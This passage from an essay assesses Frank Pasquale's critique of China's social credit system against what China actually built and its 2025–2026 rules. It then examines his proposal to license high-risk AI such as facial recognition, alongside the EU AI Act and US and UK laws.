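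This is the most convincing part of his paper, because it would hold even if every prediction were correct and every customer had clicked "agree". He also thinks regulators should act early. Lobbyists for a new practice ask them to wait and see, and once the practice is common, the same lobbyists say consumers have chosen it.

### Love, pollution and points

A lender that marks people down for political activity is judging more than whether they will repay. Pasquale thought China's government was doing the same on a national scale. In "Quantifying Love", his 2018 essay for Boston Review, he wrote that its social credit system would give everyone "a single score to express a person's social value". He expected the system to be almost fully implemented around 2020, and thought China might eventually convert every activity into points.

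Pasquale calls this conversion commensuration, the reduction of unlike things to one common measure. The system would have to compare an hour at work with an hour spent visiting a lonely aunt. Filial piety, or devotion to one's parents, shows how hard that is, because a fair scorer makes allowances for circumstances. Somebody would have to decide, in numbers and for everyone, whether a nagging father deserves shorter visits from an exasperated son, whether one of three children owes a parent less time than an only child does, and whether a poor daughter owes less than a rich one.

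The essay's other main idea is the ripple effect, which Pasquale also calls the spiderweb effect. Suppose a small firm pollutes a river. In older systems, a regulator or court penalizes the firm or its managers, and the matter ends there, however harsh the penalty. Under social credit, Pasquale wrote, the firm's executive might also pay more for loans, be unable to fly and have his children refused by preferred schools. If an activist's score fell, her friends' and relatives' scores might fall too. He added that the system had no appeal mechanism, so a bank could file false reports about its best customer to keep rival banks away, and the customer would never find out.

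Pasquale draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that different goods should go to people on different grounds. Walzer calls it tyranny when one way of distributing goods dominates areas where it does not belong. Few people mind if a billionaire buys a beautiful couch, but most object if he buys an election or first place in the queue for a kidney. Pasquale thinks reputation points can dominate other areas as money does.

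This is why he calls commensuration "an irremediable flaw" that better data and fair hearings would not fix. Suppose a perfect record showed that a man owes 5,000 yuan and visits his mother every Sunday. A hearing could correct the size of the debt or add a missed Sunday, but it could not determine how many Sundays make up for 5,000 yuan, because no fact about the man answers that question. Once visits earn points, his mother also can no longer be sure whether he comes to see her or to raise his score.

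Courts also put numbers on unlike things, for instance when they award damages for a lost leg. But an award settles one claim and does not affect how the claimant is later treated at an airport or a school. Commensuration is therefore most dangerous when combined with the ripple effect. Pasquale's own remedy, paying teachers and carers properly, also puts a price on care, although a wage pays for a carer's time rather than rating how much a daughter loves her parents.

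### What China built

Pasquale's description of the system was partly wrong. Creemers writes in *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems* that social credit is "not, in fact, one system". Mac Síthigh and Siems, in *The Chinese Social Credit System*, distinguish between national blacklists, city pilots and commercial scores. The courts keep one blacklist, and regulators keep many others, which cover companies as well as people.

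| Part | What counts | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Court blacklist | Defying a court judgment, typically by not paying a debt | No flights, high-speed trains or luxury hotels |
| Regulators' blacklists and company records | Serious breaches of the rules in a field, such as food safety | Trouble getting licences, public contracts and subsidies |
| City pilots | Offences and good deeds, often scored in points | Small rewards, priority services and some restrictions |
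| Commercial scores, such as Sesame Credit | Payments, purchases, assets and social contacts | Easier credit and no deposits |

The single national score does not exist. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law, reports in *Untrustworthy* that neither the government's 2014 plan for the system nor any other high-level legal authority mentions one. In fairness to Pasquale, as late as 2019 Mac Síthigh and Siems thought that every citizen might eventually get a score.

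Pasquale was right that some authorities give points for filial piety. Mac Síthigh and Siems describe pilots in Rongcheng and Suining in which each resident started with 1,000 points. People lost points for running red lights, drunk driving or having a child without official permission, and could regain them by caring for elderly relatives. Residents were graded from A to D on their total, and a low grade could restrict applications for housing and welfare. Daum considers such schemes much less important, because a drunk driver has more to fear from the criminal penalty than from the lost points, and most residents don't know the schemes exist.

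Pasquale also wrote that "millions of people with low scores" could not travel. Cao (2018), in *Millions of trips banned in 2017 for noncompliance with court rulings*, gives official figures of 9.36 million blocked flights and 3.67 million blocked high-speed rail journeys by the end of 2017. These are trips rather than people, and the courts blocked them because the buyers had not obeyed rulings, not because they had low scores.

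The 2020 book repeats the mistake. In the published excerpt, Pasquale writes that China uses scores "created from surveillance data" to decide which trains and planes people can board, where they can stay and which schools their children can attend. These restrictions all have some basis in fact, but they come mainly from the courts' treatment of debtors and are narrower than he suggests. China Justice Observer lists flights, the fastest trains and star-rated hotels as barred to debtors, who may still take a hard berth on an ordinary train. Xinhua's *High-end hotels ban debt defaulters in Chongqing* (2018) reports that the city's four- and five-star hotels had turned defaulters away 2,187 times in about ten months. The school rule covers expensive private education. Four years before the social credit plan, China Daily (2010) reported that the Supreme People's Court had barred debtors from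 spending on costly schools and luxury travel.

Daum says the system collects records that the government already makes, such as fines, permits and licences. It does not depend mainly on surveillance. Pasquale also leaves out a reason for the restrictions on debtors, which is that money spent on a first-class ticket could have gone to the creditor.

Pasquale was largely right about the ripple effect. Daum, who rejects most of the popular picture, confirms that agencies agree to punish each other's offenders. A company that the food regulator blacklists for selling tainted food may have trouble when it applies to run a securities business. Pasquale's polluter could lose public contracts and subsidies in the same way. The polluter could probably still fly, though, unless he also defied a court judgment or got onto a separate list for passengers who break transport rules.

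The claim that there is no appeal misstated the rules, though it was closer to the truth in practice. Mac Síthigh and Siems report that authorities must notify people before listing them, that some agencies review their own decisions and that people can in principle go to court. They add that observers doubt how well these safeguards work. Daum himself notes that China lacks independent courts.

The closest match to Pasquale's single score was a private one, Sesame Credit, run by Alibaba's financial affiliate. It gives users between 350 and 950 points, based partly on their behaviour and social relationships. Mac Síthigh and Siems repeat rumours that having high-scoring friends raises a user's score. Users with high scores can rent flats and bicycles without a deposit, appear more prominently on dating sites and sometimes get priority in hospitals. But in early 2018, months before Pasquale's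 essay came out, China's central bank declined to renew the licences for private scores of this kind, though they could apparently continue for purposes other than credit.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

Since then the government has been writing rules about what agencies may record and punish. In March 2025, the central offices of the Communist Party and the government issued the guidelines that form the current framework, which Backer (2025) reprints with a rough translation in *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System*. The guidelines let cities and departments evaluate individuals, but only as a reference for giving rewards, and the evaluations may not include private information or information unrelated to credit. Any penalty that takes away rights must have a basis in national or local legislation. However, a central policy document is enough to create a blacklist, and the guidelines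 call for new blacklists covering the property market, the internet, recruitment and energy contracts. They also make data sharing between agencies the default.

People and companies can now get off the lists more predictably. *Corporate Reputation in China*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, explains the credit repair rules in force since April 2026. Authorities publish minor breaches for up to three months, ordinary ones for three months to a year, and serious ones for one to three years. After the minimum period, a company that has put things right can apply for early removal through the Credit China website, and an answer is normally due within ten working days. Records come down automatically at the end of the maximum period. But according to Economic Daily's *No Shortcut to Credit Repair* (2026), repair changes a record's status from unrepaired to repaired and never deletes the history.

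The financial regulator's blacklist, which took effect on 1 October 2026, combines safeguards with penalties that spread from one area to others. Ni Runzhuo (2026) reports in *Rules Issued for Lists of Seriously Untrustworthy Entities* that it covers conduct such as obtaining loans by fraud or licences by bribery. The regulator must give notice and hear objections before it lists anyone, and people can apply to leave the list after a year if they meet three conditions. Dong Ximiao, an economist Ni interviewed, approvingly described the core of the rules as joint punishment across departments, under which someone untrustworthy in one place faces restrictions everywhere.

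The court blacklist also remains in use, although Cao (2026), in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*, reports that the number of people added to it keeps falling. The government published a draft national social credit law in 2022, but it had still not passed in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. Companies are closer than citizens to having one overall rating, since a government plan from spring 2026, which CMS also describes, aims to evaluate every enterprise under a unified system.

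Chinese commentators confuse the parts of the system too. In Caixin's *Does "Credit China" Cure Every Credit Problem?* (2026), Liu Xinhai complains that a well-known economist's video conflated public records, bank credit, court defaults and platform ratings, which could send people to the wrong office or to fraudulent "credit repair" agents.

### Approval and restraint

Genia Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users and found that 80 percent approved of social credit and about 1 percent disapproved. Wealthier, better-educated and urban respondents were especially favourable. Kostka suggests that they see it as a way to improve their lives and to deal with fraud and broken contracts, which Chinese institutions often fail to punish.

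The survey is weak evidence against the idea that people tolerate the system only out of fear. Respondents in an authoritarian state may hide their views, and far more of them used commercial scores than belonged to government pilots, so they may have been approving of commercial benefits such as deposit-free bicycle rental. In a later experiment by Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao, *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), students who learned that the state could use social credit for repression supported it less. Public approval also doesn't resolve Walzer's objection, since a majority can favour a penalty that has nothing to do with the offence.

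Kevin Werbach, who teaches legal studies at the Wharton School, defends part of the design. In *Orwell That Ends Well* (2020), he calls social credit the world's most advanced prototype of algorithmic regulation and argues that the government means "not only to expand algorithmic control, but also to restrain it". The central bank's treatment of private scores and the 2025 ban on private information in personal evaluations both fit this reading. American data brokers face no equivalent national rule. But these restraints mostly limit what officials may record and the legal grounds on which they may punish people. They leave joint punishment in place, and the state both writes the rules and judges its own compliance.

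Cheung and Chen (2021) are more critical in *From Datafication to Data State*. They trace how officials stretched the word "credit" from repaying loans to keeping contracts, then to obeying the law and finally to living by approved values. They also describe official plans for "integrity dossiers" on students. Their account suggests that a state can partly commensurate different kinds of conduct without assigning numbers. If an unpaid debt, a safety violation and a moral lapse all count as breaches of trust, officials already have a reason to punish one with penalties meant for another.

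### The argument without the national score

Pasquale's prediction of a life lived entirely for points depended on a national score and has not come true so far. His questions about nagging fathers and only children apply to cities that reward filial piety, though the 2025 guidelines may lead even those cities to stop rewarding it, depending on what officials count as credit information. Because appeal procedures exist, his complaint about appeals now has to be about whether Chinese courts and agencies honour them.

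The objection to the ripple effect applies even without a score, as when one agency passes a blacklist to another. It is stronger against some penalties than others. It makes some sense to keep a food company out of the securities business if it lied about safety, because honesty matters in both industries, but it makes no sense to refuse a polluter's child a school place. A useful test is whether the original misconduct gives the second institution its own reason to act. Pasquale does not state this test, but it fits his use of Walzer.

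Western practice can fail this test too. The United States denies passports to parents who owe more than $2,500 in child support, a penalty much like China's limits on debtors. Mac Síthigh and Siems note that American companies also use credit scores, which are meant to predict whether people will repay loans, in decisions about car insurance, phone contracts, flats and even hiring. Someone who falls behind on her card payments after an illness may then be refused a job that doesn't involve handling money, even though no government has blacklisted her.

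## Bans, moratoria and licences

In *Licensure as Data Governance*, a 2021 essay for the Knight Institute, Pasquale points out that many US states stop employers from using credit scores, and that California, Hawaii and Massachusetts bar their use in car insurance. Lenders in those states can still use them. Such laws ban particular uses of a tool rather than the tool itself, and most of Pasquale's proposals do the same.

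### How firmly he says it

In his LPE Project essay, Pasquale writes that "several second-wave researchers and advocates" ask whether it would be better to ban facial recognition systems, or at least to license them only for "socially productive uses". He clearly sympathises with them but leaves their question open, and he does not ask for a moratorium. Two years after the Knight Institute essay, he developed its proposal with Gianclaudio Malgieri, a data protection scholar at Leiden. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) report that many people consider facial recognition "deserving of a ban", and then recommend licences that would allow a few of the most valuable uses and prevent the rest.

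Pasquale is blunter about finance, writing in *Humans Judged by Machines* that lawmakers "should discourage or ban" predatory, creepy and subordinating financial inclusion, although "discourage" could mean as little as a warning label. He strongly criticises emotion recognition in his Real Life essay but proposes no law there. *Affective computing at work* (Pasquale, 2024) discusses reasons for regulating software that attributes emotions to workers.

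He also accepts contact tracing for infectious disease.

| Use | Remedy | Strength of the wording | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading criminality from faces | Perhaps no research at all | Tentative | 2018 column |
| Facial recognition in general | A ban, or licences for some uses | Other people's question, left open | LPE Project |
| The three harmful kinds of inclusion | Discouragement or a ban | A recommendation to lawmakers | Pasquale |
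| A database of terrorists' faces | A licence | "may be reasonable" | Knight Institute |
| Early detection of infection clusters | A licence | "entirely reasonable" | Knight Institute |
| Catching speeders or benefits fraud by face | No licence | Firm | Knight Institute |
| Spotting Parkinson's disease from mouse movements | A licence for health care providers, none for anyone who would discriminate | "would likely forbid" the second | Malgieri and Pasquale |

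Pasquale mostly agrees with the common objection to bans that the law should prohibit harmful uses of a technology, not the technology itself. *Against AI Half Measures* challenges this position, objecting that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether some systems should exist at all. Licensing searches for terrorists' faces means accepting that the software should exist, because somebody has to build and maintain it before anyone can hold a licence for it.

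### Unlawful until approved

Ordinary liability applies only after a product has harmed someone. The injured person or a regulator then has to find out what happened and prove that the company broke the law. Pasquale thinks this approach fails for software that judges people, because trade secrecy hides how the software works and because a fine that would ruin a small business is trivial to a very large one.

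Under a licence, the use is unlawful until the applicant has justified it. The scheme that Malgieri and Pasquale propose would go roughly like this:

1. The provider writes a statement showing that its system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable.
2. A public authority examines the statement and makes it, or a summary, available to the public.
3. The authority licenses the system for particular purposes or refuses.
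4. Audits and renewals check that the provider keeps its promises, much as older drivers have to show that they can still see. Courts continue to hear cases about harm.

The idea of justification comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires whoever controls personal data to prove that they comply with it. Malgieri and Pasquale read this as a presumption that an automated decision is unlawful until the controller shows otherwise. The GDPR does not generally require approval in advance, and they want to add that requirement. They would also require the controller to show that the algorithm was not originally developed for another purpose, such as a military one.

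In the case of Ana, the nurse whom a hospital group's software ranked near the bottom, licensing would have required the vendor to defend the software's twelve-month target before any hospital used it. An auditor could test most of the five conditions, at least in principle, and a first-wave reformer would welcome them. If a system is secure, fair, accurate and easy to correct, a regulator could refuse it a licence only because it is inappropriate. Pasquale's deeper objections to machine evaluation therefore depend on the appropriateness condition, and he concedes in the Knight Institute essay that somebody still has to work out the grounds for refusing a licence.

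Pasquale gives the example of databases of American patients' prescriptions. In the 2000s, companies assured patients that these would help doctors in an emergency room far from home. That use made little money at first and did not spread. Insurers instead used the databases to find people with existing illnesses and deny them cover. A licence limited to emergency care would have made the insurers' use unlawful from the start. Researchers would still be free to publish the general finding about mouse movements and Parkinson's disease.

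Sharma (2025) would license the engineers instead, because bad data and weak methods have led to harmful products. Licensing might improve the ranking of nurses, but a highly qualified engineer can still build an excellent tool for a purpose nobody should pursue.

### One face search under three rules

Suppose a sheriff's office compares camera stills with the state's driving-licence photographs. It runs 2,000 searches a year for suspects, mostly in theft and fraud cases, and another 30 for missing people.

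A ban ends all 2,030 searches. It is easy to administer, since nobody has to decide which searches are worthwhile, and a man like Robert Dillon never appears on a list of candidates. The missing people and their families are among those who lose out. Officers can also get around a ban by asking another force to run the picture, as officers in San Francisco and Austin have done.

A moratorium stops the same searches until a condition is met, and that condition determines which concerns the moratorium addresses. If the searches resume once the software passes an accuracy test, the moratorium addresses false matches but not the worry about oppression. If they resume only after the legislature votes for them, its members can at least consider both. If the moratorium has a fixed end date, the police only have to wait until that date. California's moratorium on facial recognition in police body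 cameras expired this way at the start of 2023.

Under a licence, the sheriff would have to choose which searches to defend. He would probably win approval for searches in missing-person and murder cases. He might be refused in petty fraud cases, since Pasquale compares using such software against benefits fraud to killing a fly with a sledgehammer. The authority could also set conditions, such as requiring detectives to have other evidence against a suspect before they put his photograph in a line-up. Detroit's police accepted a similar rule in 2024 to settle a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest.

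The accuracy condition would be hard to apply, though, because nobody knows how often the software fails on surveillance stills. That gap helps the sheriff under ordinary liability, where Dillon has to prove that the police did something wrong, but it would count against the sheriff under a licence, which requires proof that the software is good enough. A strict authority would refuse every application until somebody built a proper test, which would amount to a moratorium, while a lenient one would accept test results from mugshots and approve nearly everything.

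An auditor also has to check a log of searches afterwards, because there is no other way to tell whether an officer was looking for a missing girl or someone suspected of benefit fraud.

### Too new, then too popular

The default matters most while a practice is new. The finance chapter describes lobbyists as first asking regulators to wait and later protesting, "How dare you interfere with consumer choice!" A regulator who accepts both arguments will never find a good time to act.

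Even without lobbyists, regulators can face what an expert interviewed in August 2026 for Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert* calls the Collingridge dilemma, in which it is either too soon to tell how to regulate a technology or too late to do anything about it. Italy's data protection authority acted late when it blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT in early 2023. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but they report that many users suffered emotional distress because they had come to depend on the software. By then, either blocking the software or leaving it running could hurt people.

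The timing argument is strong against insurers and lenders who track their customers. Each customer who accepts tracking makes it more expensive for others to refuse, so wide adoption is poor evidence of what people want. The argument also applies to policing, because once a department can point to thousands of arrests from facial recognition, as New York's can, a ban sounds like a decision to let criminals go.

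But a regulator cannot use the argument to predict which new practices will turn out badly. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, sees a recurring pattern from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, in which people feel wonder, then fear, and then pass laws that suppress experiments and protect established firms. Early bans do the least harm when hardly anyone wants what they prohibit. Pasquale mentions laws against employers implanting microchips under their workers' skin, which few employers would want to do.

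In his Knight Institute essay, Pasquale concedes that regulators might exempt existing practices and require licences only for new ones. This fits badly with the rest of his argument, because it would spare the practices that lobbyists had defended longest and give those already using them an advantage over newcomers.

### Small firms and free speech

Dickinson's worry about established firms applies to licences in general, since a large company can afford the lawyers and auditors that an application requires. Pasquale responds that licensing should begin with the largest firms and the most troubling practices. He suggests a threshold of sensitive data on a million people, and notes that the EU already imposes some duties only on platforms with at least 45 million users there. Applicants' fees could help pay for the regulator, as drug companies' fees do for the US Food and Drug Administration.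 This would save taxpayers money, but it would also give the regulator a reason to please applicants.

Malgieri and Pasquale admit that a company's size is a poor guide to the danger it poses, because a start-up that scores students can do serious harm. They therefore prefer to give small firms lighter duties rather than exempt them outright. The number of people affected would be a better measure than staff or revenue. Clearview AI, which sells face searches to the police, was a small company when it copied billions of photographs from the internet.

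Clearview has also argued that the First Amendment gives it a right to gather and analyse those pictures. An Illinois court considered that claim in 2021, in a lawsuit the ACLU brought under the state's biometric privacy law. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, which a law passes if it serves an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Pasquale hopes courts would apply the same test to licensing, which he compares to requiring a permit for a parade.

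That comparison may weaken his case. American courts accept parade permits when officials apply narrow and definite standards, and "appropriate" is neither. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, also treat the constitution as a constraint on licensing AI models. But this problem mainly affects rules about private companies. The sheriff cannot claim free speech protection, because the First Amendment protects people from the government.

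### What legislators have done

Some recent laws resemble Pasquale's proposals, which is no evidence that he inspired them. The closest is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans, among other things:

- social scoring that leads to bad treatment in an unrelated area of life, or to treatment out of proportion to the conduct;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone;
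- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or from security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- live facial recognition by police in public places, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent terrorist attacks and other imminent threats to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes.

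The first ban covers much of what Pasquale calls the ripple effect. The exceptions to the last ban work rather like licences, because national law must permit them and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. But the Act does not ban software that forecasts where crime will happen, or searches that use recorded pictures, like the one that led to Dillon. It classes those searches as high-risk and usually requires approval for them, except when they are used to identify a suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the offence. The search that led to Dillon might therefore not have needed approval under the Act.

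Malgieri and Pasquale called the draft Act "timid", partly because providers of high-risk systems would not have to publish their justifications. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems.

American cities moved earlier and less steadily. San Francisco stopped its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing in 2020. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020 and loosened the ban in 2022. In 2021, Virginia required local police to get the legislature's permission to use the technology, then a year later allowed a list of uses, subject to an accuracy standard that relies on NIST's tests. That standard addresses the objection about error, while the objection about power is addressed mostly through the list of permitted uses. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a bill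 to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition until Congress expressly allows it, but it has not become law.

British police scan faces in crowds under general powers and data protection law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had done so unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to set up the cameras. The government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025.

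China's rules on facial recognition, which took effect in June 2025, forbid face cameras in hotel rooms, changing rooms and public toilets. Companies may not make a face scan the only way to prove identity if another method would work. Anyone who stores face data on 100,000 people must file details with the authorities. The threshold resembles Pasquale's, but companies file after collecting the data. The rules also allow cameras in public places where public security requires them, which gives the state wide discretion.

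### Who would refuse a licence

A licensing system needs an official who can refuse licences. Squitieri complains that Pasquale never settles who this would be in *New Laws of Robotics*. Pasquale calls for independent regulatory bodies in the chapter on judging people, mentions "dedicated regulators" elsewhere in the book, and spoke in an interview of agencies like those of the New Deal. Squitieri concludes that Pasquale means federal regulators. Squitieri finds this odd because Pasquale worries so much about central control of professional judgment, and a single federal rulebook can impose as much uniformity as a single algorithm. He would give the states the leading role, so that each could try its own rules and learn from the others' mistakes.

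The history of face searches supports him. Illinois passed the law that the ACLU used against Clearview, and cities and states have written most of the American limits on police use. On AI more generally, states introduced over 1,200 bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). A central government may also use its power to prevent regulation. Hendrix reports in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025) that the president signed an order in December 2025 intended to limit state rules on AI.

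The weakness of local rules is that data crosses borders. One Florida agency searched for Dillon on another's system, and credit bureaus sell scores nationwide. A national minimum that states could exceed would address much of Squitieri's objection. Pasquale leaves some room for this, since he would let local bodies develop their own standards, but Squitieri considers the role he gives them marginal.

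Malgieri and Pasquale accept that the standards bodies to which the EU delegates technical rules know too little about civil rights. They would still assign licensing to these bodies if nobody created anything better, and they expect the bodies to adapt if given more money and authority.

Licensing police searches is also difficult because the applicant and the regulator belong to the same government. A drug regulator can turn down a company with little pressure from the rest of the state, but an official who turns down the interior ministry may soon lose the job. In a country without independent courts, nobody could overrule the ministry. Pasquale asks for independent regulators, but he says much less about how to protect their independence than about what applicants should have to prove.
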